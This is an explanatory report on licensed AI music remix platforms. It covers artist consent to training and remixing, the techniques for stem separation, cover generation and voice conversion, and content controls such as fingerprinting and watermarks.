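A singer who accepts mashups may still object to a particular partner, such as an ex-husband or a performer convicted of assault. Services could address this by letting artists block others by name, but none has announced such a feature. It is also unclear whether artists will be able to choose song by song. Reports about Spotify's tool refer to artists making their "catalogs" available, which may mean that the choice covers all their songs at once or may just be shorthand. Udio might treat new songs differently, as its chief executive, Andrew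 Sanchez, floated the idea of letting higher-paying users remix new releases before everyone else.

### Consent to training

Labels have been more willing to promise to seek artists' consent for what users make than for AI training. Before the Udio deal, Grainge told Universal's staff that the company would seek explicit consent whenever AI imitated an artist's voice or reworked or mashed up existing songs, according to Complete Music Update (2025). Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, promised artists a choice over the use of their "name, image, likeness or voice" in new AI-generated songs. Neither promise covered training. The Council of Music Makers, a British alliance of creators' groups, welcomed Grainge's commitment but objected to the implication that Universal was assuming consent in every other case.

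Complete Music Update's *Warner Music boss outlines AI strategy of “legislate, litigate and license”* (2025) suggests that labels' promises to seek artists' consent mostly cover uses for which they need it anyway. Artists' contracts usually cover copyrights but not broad rights over identity, so a label that licensed an artist's voice without asking could be liable. This explanation fits Warner's promise better than Universal's, because Grainge also promised to ask about remixes, which Universal could often license without the artist's consent.

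The music lawyer Jason Boyarski has said that some labels already take the position that they "technically don't need special approvals to train", according to AXS TV. Another lawyer, Audrey Benoualid, said in April 2026 that deals were starting to treat training and outputs differently.

Universal's position may have changed since 2025. Planet Money's *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music* (2026) reports that Universal lets artists opt in or out of AI training. That wording doesn't make clear whether an artist's recordings are used if the artist never answers.

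### When several people made the song

The day after Universal announced its Udio deal, the Music Artists Coalition, an American advocacy group, asked what would happen if the writers or performers on one track disagreed about training, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG’s Udio deal prompts questions from Irving Azoff*. None of the services has publicly answered. Music Business Worldwide's *After Universal and Merlin deals, Spotify inks agreement with Kobalt* (2026) points out that Spotify's announcement with Kobalt didn't explain how the deal would apply to songs with several writers and publishers either.

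Kobalt and ElevenLabs avoided most of the problem by leaving such songs out. Kobalt must control all of a composition's mechanical rights (the rights to copy it in recordings), and Merlin must have cleared the recording. Music Business Worldwide's *Kobalt’s AI deal with Suno rival ElevenLabs guarantees publishing ‘parity’* quotes these conditions from a note to Kobalt's clients. "Night Ferry", the invented song with two writers at different publishers, would be excluded even if both writers wanted to take part. The rule also doesn't resolve disagreements between two Kobalt writers. Leaving out co-written songs is workable for a training set but not for a remix service, because most current hits have several writers.

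Giving every contributor a veto would sharply shrink the catalogue. If four in five musicians said yes, each deciding independently, a song with five contributors would be cleared about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and a mashup of two such songs about one time in nine. Collaborators often share managers and opinions, so the true figures would probably be higher, but a service still has a strong incentive to ask only the lead artist and the publishers.

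For a band, a label might accept consent from whoever normally approves the group's licences, such as its manager or the members who still own its name. That would be reasonable for a remix, but not for a synthetic version of a former singer's voice, which the other members have no obvious right to license.

Session musicians have even less influence. The American Federation of Musicians, which represents tens of thousands of players, sued Universal in June 2026 and is now also suing two Warner labels. Its *First Amended Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* (2026) alleges that the labels licensed its members' recordings to AI companies without paying the musicians or telling the union which recordings they were. The union relies on a "new use" clause in its collective agreement. When a label uses a recording for a purpose the agreement doesn't cover, it must pay the musicians and notify the union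 of the recording, the licensee and the intended use.

Universal replies that the clause sets no rate of its own but uses the rate in whichever other union agreement governs the new use, and that no union agreement covers AI. Warner's parent company accused the union of trying to put "a judicial thumb on the negotiation scales", since the two sides are already bargaining over their next contract. The union answers that the duty to notify applies whether or not a rate exists.

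At a hearing in July, Judge Edgardo Ramos asked the labels why they shouldn't pay the people who made the music if they were benefiting from it, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians’ union files opposition to Universal and Warner motions to dismiss*. The labels have asked Ramos to dismiss the case, and the last briefs on that request were due on 11 September. Even if the union won completely, session players would get money and information but no veto over AI uses.

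Heirs or estate managers decide for dead artists. ElevenLabs has made agreements with estates before, in 2024, when it added the voices of Judy Garland, James Dean, Burt Reynolds and Laurence Olivier to its reading app. An estate can give valid legal consent, but it also collects the fee, and none of the four could have had a view on voice cloning.

### Withdrawing consent

None of these services has published rules for withdrawing consent, and the technology limits what such rules could achieve. A service could remove a song from the list users choose from within minutes.

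Withdrawing consent is harder to apply to fan-made versions that already exist. In a closed service, the company holds every copy and can delete them all, but users who paid to make those versions would lose them. A company might compromise by leaving each version in its maker's private library and hiding it from everyone else. If one artist in a mashup withdrew, deleting it would also take away a version that the other artist was happy with and perhaps earning from. Once a user has exported a version to the open internet, nobody can reliably recall it.

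Withdrawing a song from a trained model may be impossible in practice. Training on a song makes small changes to a huge number of parameters that it shares with other songs, so engineers have no separate file to delete. Sanchez told Kobalt's members that it was fundamentally difficult, and perhaps impossible, to identify which works in Udio's training data had influenced a generated track. Developers will struggle to remove a song's influence if they can't trace it.

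The dependable way to remove a withdrawn song from a model is to train a new model from scratch without it, which is expensive. The Trichordist, a blog that campaigns for musicians' rights, warns in *The AI "License" That Isn't* that a licence might require retraining only, say, twice a year, so the song could stay in the model for months. The blog also doubts that retraining would remove the song at all. That doubt is fair if "retraining" means training the old model further, but a new model trained from scratch on other music could pick up the song only indirectly, for example through the old model's outputs.

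A fixed term, like Kobalt's two years, lets every participant leave when it ends. But the terms that Billboard and Music Business Worldwide reported leave unclear whether ElevenLabs must then stop using a model trained on Kobalt's songs. A large company can bargain for that, as Warner did over Suno's older models. An individual songwriter has no comparable leverage, so a cautious one might allow remixing but refuse training, because remixing in a closed service can largely be reversed and training mostly can't.

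AI developers would prefer blanket access to catalogues, while rights holders will probably push for consent they can restrict or revoke later, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Generated Music Poses Legal Quandaries Around Transparency*.

### Whether the consent is free and informed

Kobalt's chief executive, Laurent Hubert, told clients that the ElevenLabs licence offered them "true choice" and would let them make "a clear and informed decision". Kobalt has a reasonable case, since its email disclosed the length of the licence, the intended uses, the safeguards and the basis of payment. Before Starstruck's launch, its members could watch Sanchez demonstrate the app and ask him who would own the recordings. Few musicians elsewhere seem to have had as much information.

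In an open letter on 22 June 2026, thirty-one organisations of artists, songwriters and managers said that major labels and publishers have been writing to artists under existing contracts to say they will be opted in to AI uses by default. They also said that contracts for new signings include AI clauses as a standard condition. The groups want companies to ask for specific permission, explain how artists can withdraw it, and let artists refuse "without fear of penalisation". Music Business Worldwide's *Irving Azoff’s Music Artists Coalition among 31 groups warning against misuse* reprints the letter.

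The IFPI, which represents record companies worldwide, replied that its members had sued infringers, pushed for legislation and developed licences that return revenue to artists and songwriters. Even if true, this doesn't answer the complaint about default letters. But the open letter doesn't identify the companies that sent those letters, quote any of them, or name an artist whom a label punished for refusing. The open letter may not contradict Universal's promises about remixes and voices, because the default letters could concern training or come from other companies.

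Old contracts make it harder to tell what artists have already agreed to. AI Musicpreneur, summarising an April 2026 Billboard investigation, reports that some companies have written explicit AI clauses, while others rely on broad licensing terms first drafted for TikTok and Instagram. B1 Recordings, a dance label owned by Sony, gave itself "unlimited, exclusive rights" to use recordings in generative AI. BMG's German distribution contract includes an "AI Right" over songs created during its term.

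According to the same summary, Believe's October 2025 distribution agreement lets it license music to "research, train, develop and test gen AI models". A year later Believe announced the two-step opt-in for Spotify's tool and named consent and control among its principles for AI. The agreement and the opt-in are compatible if Believe asks artists before using a right it already holds. But in that case the opt-in is a company policy, which Believe could change more easily than a contract.

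A broad contract is weak evidence of what an artist wants, because someone who signed in 2005 could hardly have had generative AI in mind. The labels that Boyarski described would answer that the artist already consented by signing, which may be correct as contract law.

Bargaining power varies widely between artists. Spotify's other co-chief executive, Alex Norström, says the company wants artists "to be consenting their work into this catalog". The reported difficulty in signing current stars suggests that famous artists can refuse. An unknown band would find it much harder to refuse an AI clause in its first record deal.

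Artists who are free to refuse may still feel some pressure to join. Söderström said that when a fan remixes an artist's song, the artist's share of the streaming pool goes up. If the pool doesn't grow, that increase comes from everyone else's share, including artists who stayed out.

Musicians complain that they can't judge an offer without the financial terms. Ron Gubitz, who runs the Music Artists Coalition, said of Universal's Udio deal that "participation without fair compensation isn't partnership; it's just permission". Tiffany Red, who wrote Zendaya's "Replay" while signed to Universal, asked Planet Money what percentage of a settlement she would get if an AI company had used the song.

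Spotify says its tool rests on "consent, credit, and compensation" and will add to what artists already earn. Its announcement with Believe didn't include royalty rates or how the parties would divide the revenue. Artists may receive better information privately, as Kobalt's did. But Universal's artists can't give fully informed consent until they see the rates for the ElevenLabs platform.

### ElevenLabs' own record on consent

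Staniszewski called the Iconic Marketplace "a true breakthrough for ethical sourcing and licensing of celebrity content". Voice actors Karissa Vacker and Mark Boyett had sued ElevenLabs in a Delaware federal court, alleging that it cloned their voices to create default options on its platform, according to Music Business Worldwide. ElevenLabs settled the lawsuit in November 2025, so no court decided whether the allegation was true.

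A group of journalists and voice workers filed a broader Illinois class action on 11 May 2026. They allege that ElevenLabs extracted voiceprints, which are measurements that can identify a person's voice, from recordings without telling the speakers or getting their consent. Since 2008, Illinois has required companies to notify people and obtain a written release before collecting their voiceprints.

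Neither case involves singers or Universal's catalogue. Universal can supply recordings it owns, which reduces the risk that ElevenLabs will use audio from an unauthorised source. But owning a recording doesn't give a label rights to the voiceprints of the people who sing on it. If the software measured the voices on "Night Ferry" to change them, Mara Vale might have a claim in Illinois even though she signed away her rights in the recording. If "personalized vocal experiences" means that fans can put their own voices into songs, ElevenLabs will need consent from its users as well.

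## How software turns a recording into a new version

ElevenLabs and Universal have not published the platform's design, named the models it will run on, or said whether a fan's remix will contain any sound from the original recording. But researchers have published methods for each kind of version the companies promised, and ElevenLabs documents its existing music tools in some detail.

Suppose Mara Vale, the fictional singer on "Night Ferry", has also recorded a folk song called "Salt Road" with acoustic guitar, double bass and soft drums. The song lasts 200 seconds at 96 beats per minute, and a fan wants a dance version at 120.

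Software can remix a song, keeping Vale's recorded singing and replacing the instruments, or it can make something closer to a cover by extracting the tune and words and generating everything again with a synthetic singer. Both methods usually start by separating the vocal from the instruments.

### Splitting the recording into stems

A recording is roughly the sum of its stems, so separation software has to estimate several unknown sounds from their total. Voices and guitars often have the same frequencies at the same moment, so a simple filter can't separate them. Developers therefore train a model on songs whose original stems they have. They mix the stems, have the model separate the mix, and adjust its parameters to bring its output closer to the originals.

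Many current systems work on a spectrogram, a grid showing how strong each frequency is at each moment. To extract a vocal, a model predicts how far to turn each cell of the grid up or down, and the software converts the adjusted grid back into audio. *SubRoformer* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) first divides the recording into 128 overlapping frequency bands, with narrower bands for low notes. It also corrects each cell's phase, the position of the sound wave in its cycle.

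The usual score for separation is the signal-to-distortion ratio (SDR), measured in decibels:

SDR = 10 log₁₀ (signal energy / error energy)

The error is the difference between the true stem, which is the signal, and the software's estimate. If the error has a tenth of the signal's energy, the SDR is 10 dB. Wu and colleagues' model scored 12.69 dB on vocals after training on 600 songs, so the true vocal had 18.6 times as much energy as the error. The table gives the model's scores on four stems next to those of ACE Studio, a commercial product.

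| Stem | SubRoFormer (dB) | Error energy as a share of the stem's | ACE Studio (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocals | 12.69 | 5.4% | 11.67 |
| Bass | 11.50 | 7.1% | 11.83 |
| Drums | 12.23 | 6.0% | 10.93 |
| Everything else | 9.94 | 10.1% | 9.26 |

Each SubRoFormer score is the median over 50 test songs, so about half of the songs scored lower. SubRoFormer averaged 11.59 dB across the four stems. An older system, HT Demucs, averaged 9.00 dB, and the best system in the comparison reached 11.99 dB by using three separate networks. Vale's guitar would fall under "everything else", the hardest stem to isolate.

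ElevenLabs already sells stem separation. *Eleven Music*, its product announcement, describes options to split a song into two stems (vocals and instrumental), four or six, but gives no SDR scores. Universal could skip separation for any song whose original studio tracks it has kept, because those are the true stems, but the companies haven't mentioned supplying them.

SDR is only a rough guide to how a stem sounds. *SAM Audio* (2025) points out that two results with similar scores can sound drastically different. For example, a faint steady hiss and a few loud bursts of guitar can contain the same total energy. *Embedding-Based Intrusive Evaluation Metrics for Musical Source Separation Using MERT Representations* (2026) reports that the standard family of scores that includes SDR agrees poorly with listeners' ratings, especially for newer models that generate a singing voice afresh.

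*Beyond SDR* (2026) uses measures closer to a remixer's needs. One checks whether notes and drum hits start within 50 milliseconds of their true positions. Another estimates how much of a stem's energy comes from the right instrument.

The most familiar failure is leftover sound. A trace of guitar in Vale's vocal would be hard to hear in the folk arrangement because the real guitar covers it. The dance version removes that guitar, which exposes the trace, and if the new backing uses different chords, the trace will clash with them. An instrumental has the same problem when traces of the old singer remain in it.

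### Extracting the tune, chords, tempo and words

To generate a cover, the software needs a description of what to keep from the original. A pitch tracker follows the vocal's pitch through the song. *SongEcho* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 100 pitch readings a second. Other programs estimate the tempo and key. For the chords, software can chart how strongly each of the 12 notes from C to B sounds at each moment, across all octaves. This chart is called a chromagram.

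The software needs the timing of the words as well as their spelling, because a singer may hold one vowel for three seconds. *MPEcho* (Lee, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that locates each phoneme, a single speech sound, in Mandarin singing. On average, it placed phoneme boundaries within 33 milliseconds of those marked by human annotators, compared with 234 milliseconds for an older alignment tool. ElevenLabs' music software also returns timestamps for the lyrics of songs it generates.

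Developers have to choose how much detail to keep from the original recording. For its Qwen-Music model, the Qwen team at Alibaba reduced the pitch curve to about six readings a second and recorded each as a distance in semitones from the song's median note (*Qwen-Music Technical Report*, 2026). This preserves the outline of the tune but discards vibrato, small ornaments and most of the information about the singer's range. The team also tried chromagrams, but these carried over traces of the old arrangement, which made the model less responsive to the requested style.

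A cover made this way would have Vale's tune without her phrasing. Songwriters might not mind, but a singer could reasonably feel that the software had thrown away her contribution.

### Compressing the audio

The dance version of "Salt Road" would contain about 7.7 million numbers per stereo channel at 48,000 samples a second. That is too many for a model to generate one at a time, so most systems compress audio first.

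Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans (2026) explain in *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* that the compressed form can consist of tokens or latent vectors. A token is an entry in a fixed vocabulary, like a code number for a short slice of sound. A latent vector is a list of numbers that can take any value. A decoder turns either form back into audio.

One example is MusicGen, an open model from 2023. Its encoder cuts each second of audio into 50 slices and describes each slice with four tokens. The first token describes the slice roughly, and the other three correct that description. Each token comes from a vocabulary of 2,048. The model therefore produces 200 tokens for every second of music, or 32,000 for the 160-second dance version.

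Qwen-Music uses only 25 tokens a second, from a vocabulary of 32,768, so the same track takes 4,000 tokens. A short sequence makes it easier for a model to keep a whole song coherent, but it leaves out much of the sound's texture, which a second model has to fill in.

### Generating and mixing the new audio

A token-by-token model generates music the way a chatbot generates text. It estimates how likely each possible next token is, given the tokens so far and its instructions, then picks one and repeats. For "Salt Road", the instructions would include the lyrics, the extracted tune and a description such as "house music, female vocal". Because the choice involves chance, the same request can give a different version each time.

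A diffusion model works on a whole stretch of music at once. During training, developers add random noise to compressed recordings, and the model learns to recover the music. To make new music, the model starts from pure noise and follows the instructions as it removes a little noise at each step. Early steps settle the broad shape of the sound, and later ones refine it.

Some newer systems combine the two methods. In Qwen-Music, a language model generates a sequence of tokens that sets the song's structure, and a diffusion model turns the tokens into detailed sound. For a cover, the software gives the language model the extracted melody along with the style tags and lyrics.

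SongEcho, by contrast, is a diffusion model that receives the melody directly. At each moment in the song, the software multiplies the model's internal values by one set of numbers and adds another set to steer the model towards the right note. It calculates both sets from the melody and the model's current state. The current state matters because the half-formed music already has a tune, and the size of the correction depends on how far that tune is from the right one.

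Developers can also control how strictly a model follows its instructions. The model makes one prediction with an instruction and one without it, and the software exaggerates the difference. When Lee and colleagues set separate strengths for the style description, the lyrics, and the melody and timing, the share of correct pitches rose from 58% to 62%, and listeners' overall rating rose from 3.21 to 3.57 out of 5.

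To speed up a cover, the software can shorten the pitch curve's duration by a fifth, and the model then generates the vocal at the new tempo. For a remix, the software has to speed up Vale's recorded voice by 25% without raising the pitch. That is a large change for a slow ballad, and she may sound hurried.

The software then mixes the remix by lining up the vocal with the new beat, setting the vocal's volume, removing low frequencies that would muddy the bass, and adding effects such as reverb. A cover generator produces the voice and backing together, so a fan who wants the voice louder may have to split the result into stems again.

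### What ElevenLabs' current tools would do with the song

*Eleven Music*, ElevenLabs' guide to its current music model, v2.5, describes a feature called Audio Reference, which lets a user upload up to about 30 seconds of audio to influence the sound, tempo and mood of a new composition. ElevenLabs says the feature is "not a remixing or genre-transfer tool" and that a request such as turning a jazz track into rap may fail. Turning folk into dance music is much the same request, so it may fail too.

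A second feature, described in ElevenLabs' *Music inpainting*, comes closer. It lets users build a song from up to 30 pieces, each of which either repeats part of a stored song unchanged or contains new audio. Users can guide a new piece with up to 30 seconds of the stored song and set that guidance to one of four strengths. Because of the 30-second limit, "Salt Road" would need seven such pieces.

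The guide says the new audio will stay close to the reference's "musical characteristics", but it describes no setting that keeps the tune while changing everything else. The fan might get Vale's words set to a different melody over a dance beat.

ElevenLabs advertises inpainting as a way to "remix or transform songs across styles and moods". The fan platform may build on this feature, though this is a guess. To offer recognisable covers reliably, ElevenLabs will probably need tighter control over melody than it has documented.

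### How well generated covers keep the tune and words

Li and colleagues tested SongEcho on 90 AI-generated songs. They counted a moment as correct if the pitch of the cover was within half a semitone of the original, and 71% of moments passed. Two rival methods, which they adapted to the same base model, scored 62% and 52%. A right note fails this test if it is in the wrong octave or starts late, so the failures weren't all wrong notes. They also noticed audible noise in the weakest method's output, along with melody drift, where the singing gradually leaves the original tune.

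Thirty-three listeners then compared 45 covers, three of each song, with the originals and rated them from 1 to 5. SongEcho's average overall score was 3.82 among listeners with a musical background and 3.94 among the others, while the better rival scored 3.10 and 3.16.

Words are harder to preserve than the tune. Lee and colleagues retrained SongEcho on Chinese traditional and pop songs and tested it on 131 others. An automatic transcriber found errors in 45.6% of phonemes. Adding the exact timing of each phoneme cut this to 18.7%. The transcriber probably introduced some of those errors itself, but getting nearly one sound in five wrong would still spoil a song for somebody who knows the lyrics.

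Their system needed the melody as well as the timing. When they supplied only the phonemes, fewer than 7% of the pitches were correct. In a listening test with 25 people, the best version with both melody and phonemes scored 3.57 overall, compared with 2.92 for melody alone and 2.39 for phonemes alone.

The Qwen team compared its model with commercial services on 200 covers, half in English and half in Chinese. It measured melody error as the average distance from the original tune and used another AI model to score how well each cover matched the requested genre.

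| System | Melody error (semitones) | Phonemes wrong | Genre match (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Music, strict melody | 1.48 | 19.3% | 5.9 |
| Qwen-Music, looser melody | 1.80 | 17.5% | 7.3 |
| Suno V5.5 | 2.00 | 5.8% | 8.3 |
| Suno V5 | 1.87 | 8.5% | 7.1 |
| MiniMax Cover | 1.89 | 25.4% | 5.4 |

The two Qwen-Music rows show a trade-off between keeping the melody and changing the genre, which fans will also face. In strict mode, the model receives the melody of every sung section. In the looser mode, it receives one example of each type of section, such as a single chorus. Strict mode followed the tune more closely but was much worse at changing the genre. Li and colleagues similarly found that SongEcho tended to favour the original melody when it conflicted with the requested style. A dance version of "Salt Road" may therefore lose some of the original tune or sound less like dance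 music.

Suno's models got far more of the words right and scored higher on most measures of musical quality, so the Qwen team's lead on melody doesn't make its covers better overall. The melody measure is also lenient, because it ignores changes of key and corrects for differences in timing before comparing the notes.

The reference songs in this test were AI-generated, because Suno's systems did not accept real-world songs as references. A second test used openly licensed music and compared Qwen-Music only with MiniMax. These experiments therefore do not show how well software can rework the English-language hits that Universal would license. Listeners may also be less tolerant of a changed line in a song they have known for years.

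Evidence about the quality of ElevenLabs' music is limited to new songs rather than remakes. The Qwen team reproduced a public leaderboard that ranks models by listeners' choices between pairs of songs with vocals. Eleven Music came tenth of 14 models, with a rating of 1,022 against 1,170 for the leader, Suno V5.5. On the usual scale for such ratings, listeners would prefer Suno's song about 70% of the time. The entry for Eleven Music doesn't list a version, and Suno has since released v6.

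### Matching two songs for a mashup

An ordinary mashup needs no generated audio. According to *AutoMashup* (2025), automatic systems mostly work by matching the songs' tempos and keys and lining up their sections, for example by placing one chorus over another.

Suppose the fan wants Vale's vocal from "Salt Road", in G major at 96 beats per minute, over a soul record in A major at 100. The software speeds up the vocal by about 4% and raises it by two semitones. Each semitone multiplies a note's frequency by the twelfth root of two, so two semitones multiply it by about 1.12. If the soul record were in E minor, the vocal could stay at its original pitch, because G major and E minor use the same notes.

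Small changes like these are usually hard to notice, but larger ones can make a voice sound rushed or cartoonish. On old records, musicians who played without a click track speed up and slow down, so the software has to match the songs beat by beat.

Not every pair of songs works as a mashup. AutoMashup separates both songs into stems, estimates their keys and structures, and uses the program COCOLA to score how well the parts go together. AutoMashup reports a strong correlation between these scores and how good the mashups sounded. A platform could use such a score to suggest songs to combine with a given one. Songs don't have to be similar to score highly. Mashups can work because the styles or lyrics clash, as long as the rhythm and harmony agree.

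### Changing the singer

Voice conversion starts from an isolated vocal. The software extracts the words, pitch curve and loudness, and leaves out, as far as it can, the features that identify the singer. A second model then rebuilds the singing in another voice, using recordings of that voice as a guide. To put Joel Marsh on "Salt Road", the service would convert Vale's vocal stem and mix the result with the backing, perhaps in a lower key. The same method could put the fan's own voice into the song.

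*An Extensive Analysis of the Singing Voice Conversion Challenge 2025 Evaluation Results* (Violeta, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) assessed 25 submissions and six baseline systems alongside real recordings. In crowd-sourced listening tests, five systems showed no statistically significant difference from real recordings in how well they preserved the singer's identity. None matched real singing in naturalness; the best scored about 3.7 out of 5, compared with 3.9 for real recordings. Listeners judged the singing style correct about 70% of the time for the best systems and 90% for real recordings. The systems had the most trouble with breathy singing, slides between notes and vibrato.

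Systems in the 2025 contest had to change how a singer sang, for example by adding vibrato, while keeping the voice the same. They didn't have to swap one singer for another, so the identity result is less impressive than it sounds. The previous contest, in 2023, did test swaps. Its best system sounded as natural as real recordings, but listeners recognised the target singer in only 65% of its samples, compared with 80% of genuine recordings of that singer.

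A converted vocal on "Salt Road" might therefore sound natural but not quite convince Marsh's fans. It would probably also keep much of Vale's phrasing, because basic conversion changes the tone of a voice more than the way it moves between notes. Cover generators offer even less control over the voice. SongEcho lets users choose a male or female singer but not a particular person.

### Consent to training and consent to input

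An opt-in rule can cover the songs fans choose from, the recordings developers use to train the model, or both. If it covers only the songs fans choose from, nobody can remake "Salt Road" unless Vale agrees, but developers may have trained the model on recordings by artists who never agreed to that use.

In the dance version, those artists might be house producers. Vale supplies the tune and the words, but the drum sounds, bass lines and build-ups come from what the model learned about house music, and so from house producers' recordings. A rule about which songs fans may pick doesn't protect those producers, because the fan isn't remaking one of their songs.

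If developers train a model only on the work of consenting artists, artists can decide whether their recordings are used for training. But the model can also process songs that weren't in its training data. Unless the service also restricts uploads, a fan could give it a recording by an artist who refused. The service therefore needs consent rules for both training and uploads if it wants to respect the artists whose work trains the model and those whose songs fans remake.

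The first rule is also easier to check than the second. An outsider can test it by searching the catalogue and trying to upload a missing song. Checking the second requires a complete record of the training data, which few companies publish. Modrzejewski and colleagues caution that licensing deals do not by themselves prove where all of a model's training data came from, or that musicians consented.

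A general model can hold information about particular artists even when the prompt doesn't name them. In *Ghost in the Encoder*, Vohra, Kyirong and colleagues (2026) gave the lyrics of 2,000 songs by 100 artists to ACE-Step 1.5, an open song generator, after disguising any mention of an artist's own name. A simple classifier identified the right artist from the model's internal values 34% of the time, compared with 8.5% for a classifier that used only word counts and 1% for guessing.

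Some of this carried over into the sound. A classifier that analysed only the generated audio identified the right artist 11% of the time, compared with 45% for the original recordings. Filters that block artists' names would miss this effect.

The experiment doesn't prove that ACE-Step had learned from those artists' records. The contents of its training set, about 1.8 million songs, are undocumented, and lyrics about trucks and heartbreak would push any model towards country music. But the classifier also beat chance when Vohra and colleagues compared artists within one genre, so genre can't explain the whole result.

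General models can also reproduce songs from their training data. This seems to be rare in ordinary use, but a determined user can cause it. *YuE* (2025) describes a test in which the developers of an open song generator used it to make 1,200 songs from excerpts and lyrics in its training set. Even the closest matches were much less similar to the originals than known cover versions are. But Vohra and colleagues recount that other researchers later got the same model to replicate songs by giving it the songs' lyrics.

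*Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026) describes a more controlled design. Its model takes recordings instead of text as instructions and logs which ones it used. An audit found that the output rarely reproduced training recordings missing from that log. The authors treat their counts as minimums because they examined only matches flagged by an automatic search and left out bass and drums. They also warn that a different catalogue would need its own audit. Tracing subtler influences is harder and matters mainly for payment.

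Saying that a model was "trained only on" certain music can mislead. Li and colleagues trained SongEcho only on AI-generated songs to reduce copyright problems. But they built it on ACE-Step, an existing model already trained on other recordings, and their 69,379 training songs came from Suno, which the labels accuse of copying their catalogues. SongEcho may therefore have learned indirectly from many artists who were given no choice.

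SongEcho also needed little training data of its own. It got 65% of pitches right when trained on only 1,000 songs, compared with 71% when trained on the full set. A company could train a remix feature on songs by a few hundred consenting artists and truthfully advertise this, even though the underlying model had learned from millions of other songs.

ElevenLabs already offers this kind of additional training through its Finetunes feature, which adapts the general music model to a customer's own tracks in about five to ten minutes. Qualifying business customers may use catalogues they fully own. If ElevenLabs adapted its model to each participating artist, the artist's consent would cover the adaptation but not the general model.

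A full service also contains other models, such as a stem separator, a pitch tracker and a voice converter. Few artists are likely to object to a pitch tracker, because it can't reproduce anyone's song. A voice converter deserves more scrutiny, because its training data consists of people's voices. One of the baseline systems in the 2025 voice conversion contest had trained on about 100,000 hours of speech and 7,000 hours of singing.

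## What users may make and where they may share it

The only control that Universal Music Group and ElevenLabs have confirmed for their platform is that the songs will come from participating artists. They didn't mention filters, watermarks, AI labels, sharing or downloads in the announcement. Udio, Spotify and Suno have revealed more about their own rules.

### Choosing a song

An opt-in service starts with a list of permitted songs. On Starstruck, Udio's planned app, users must always select a specific artist and song, and Hu reports that the app won't make generic music. Choosing a song first makes rules easier to enforce than on a service where users start with an empty text box. Once a fan picks "Night Ferry", the software can look up which changes the song's makers allow and whom to pay.

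The list has to specify recordings as well as artists. Mara Vale might agree to remixes of her Universal albums, but another company may own her early live album. The list may also have to vary by country, because a licence can cover only some countries.

### Checking what users type and upload

Users can bring in songs and voices that aren't on the list. A fan might type the name of a singer who has refused to take part, misspell it, or describe her so precisely that the model imitates her. Descriptions are much harder to block than names. In 2025 ElevenLabs' Music API rejected prompts that named a band or musician and suggested a reworded prompt. The fan platform will need a more selective filter, since fans will come to it for particular artists.

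Services that let users write lyrics, as Starstruck will, should also compare those lyrics with existing songs. Otherwise a user could paste in the words of a song whose writers refused consent and have a participating artist sing them.

If "personalized vocal experiences" include the fan's own voice, ElevenLabs will have to accept recordings from users, and some people will upload commercial tracks instead. Services can detect these with audio fingerprinting, which identifies a recording from measurements of its sound.

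A common method starts from a spectrogram, the same grid of frequencies over time that stem separators use. The software keeps only the strongest points and stores them in pairs. If "Night Ferry" has a strong note at 440 Hz, 62 seconds in, and another at 660 Hz half a second later, the database records both frequencies, the half-second gap and the pair's position in the song. If an uploaded clip has the same pair two seconds in, the clip may begin 60 seconds into "Night Ferry". One pair proves little because other songs will contain it too, but if hundreds of pairs give the same starting time, the match is almost certain.

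Noise and compression remove some of these points but usually leave enough for a match. Changing the speed makes matching harder. If the user plays the recording 25% faster, the notes move to 550 and 825 Hz and the gap shrinks to 0.4 seconds, so a simple lookup finds nothing. The service can repeat the search at several speeds, but this takes more computing.

This kind of fingerprint identifies a recording, not a composition. Whitney Houston's "I Will Always Love You" wouldn't match Dolly Parton's, and an AI-generated cover would probably match neither. According to *AI Music With Major-Label Support*, Universal and Sony have said they will use technology from SoundPatrol, which compares learned embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network calculates from audio. Developers train the network to give related pieces of music similar lists, so the software can connect a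 generated track with its source even if none of the original sound survives. They still have to set a similarity threshold loose enough to catch heavily reworked covers but strict enough to avoid flagging songs that merely share a genre.

### Enforcing an artist's limits

Sanchez told users in *A New Era of Music* that artists will "set permissions for what and how you can create" on Udio's new platform. How well a service can enforce those permissions depends on what the artist objects to.

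The service can easily enforce a ban on mashups by leaving the song out of its mashup tool, and a limit on speed changes by measuring speed with software. A ban on sexual or political lyrics is harder to enforce, because a filter that blocks particular words will miss innuendo and may reject harmless lines. No filter can reliably enforce a ban on remakes that make the artist sound ridiculous.

Users might also get around a restriction by combining edits. If Vale allows remixes but not mashups, a fan could make a remix with no instruments, upload it as a new recording and put it over somebody else's track. To prevent this, the service would have to keep a record of the songs behind each version and apply their restrictions to every later edit.

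### Watermarks and AI-music detectors

A watermark is a signal that software adds to the audio, ideally too faint for listeners to notice. With the right detector, a distributor can recognise a track it has never seen before, but only if the company that generated the track watermarked it. Fingerprinting adds nothing to the audio, but it works only if the recording, or something close to it, is already in a database.

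Sanchez told Kobalt's members that every Starstruck version would carry an inaudible watermark. Udio also plans to fingerprint each version so that distributors and streaming services can compare new uploads with Starstruck's output and block any matches. Hu points out that this depends on those companies agreeing to check. Distributors can refuse AI music. In April 2026, Believe blocked the distribution of music made with Suno, before it became Suno's partner, according to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026).

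Suno's terms let it add a fingerprint, watermark or metadata to show which plan a user was on and whether they downloaded the song legitimately. Metadata is information stored in the file alongside the audio, and converting the file can delete it. A watermark could remain in a recording made while the song plays, which might let Suno tell an unauthorised copy from a proper download.

Watermark detectors make two kinds of error, and reducing one tends to increase the other. Suppose a service hides the same 32-bit pattern in every track. In unmarked music, the detector reads essentially random bits, each with a 50% chance of matching the pattern. Suppose also that compression has a 10% chance of corrupting each bit of a real watermark. The table shows the results for two possible rules.

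| Matching bits required | Marked tracks missed | Unmarked tracks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| at least 28 of 32 | 21% | about 1 in 104,000 |
| at least 24 of 32 | 0.3% | about 1 in 286 |

A longer pattern, or one repeated throughout the song, would reduce both errors, but heavier editing would corrupt more bits. *How Robust Is Audio Watermarking in Generative AI Models?* (Wen et al., 2025) tested nine watermarking schemes against 22 types of distortion in 109 settings, and no scheme survived them all. Surviving them all is a demanding standard, since some distortions also spoil the music, but someone trying to remove a watermark needs only one method that works. Running the track through another AI cover generator might remove the watermark, because the generator rebuilds the sound from the tune and words.

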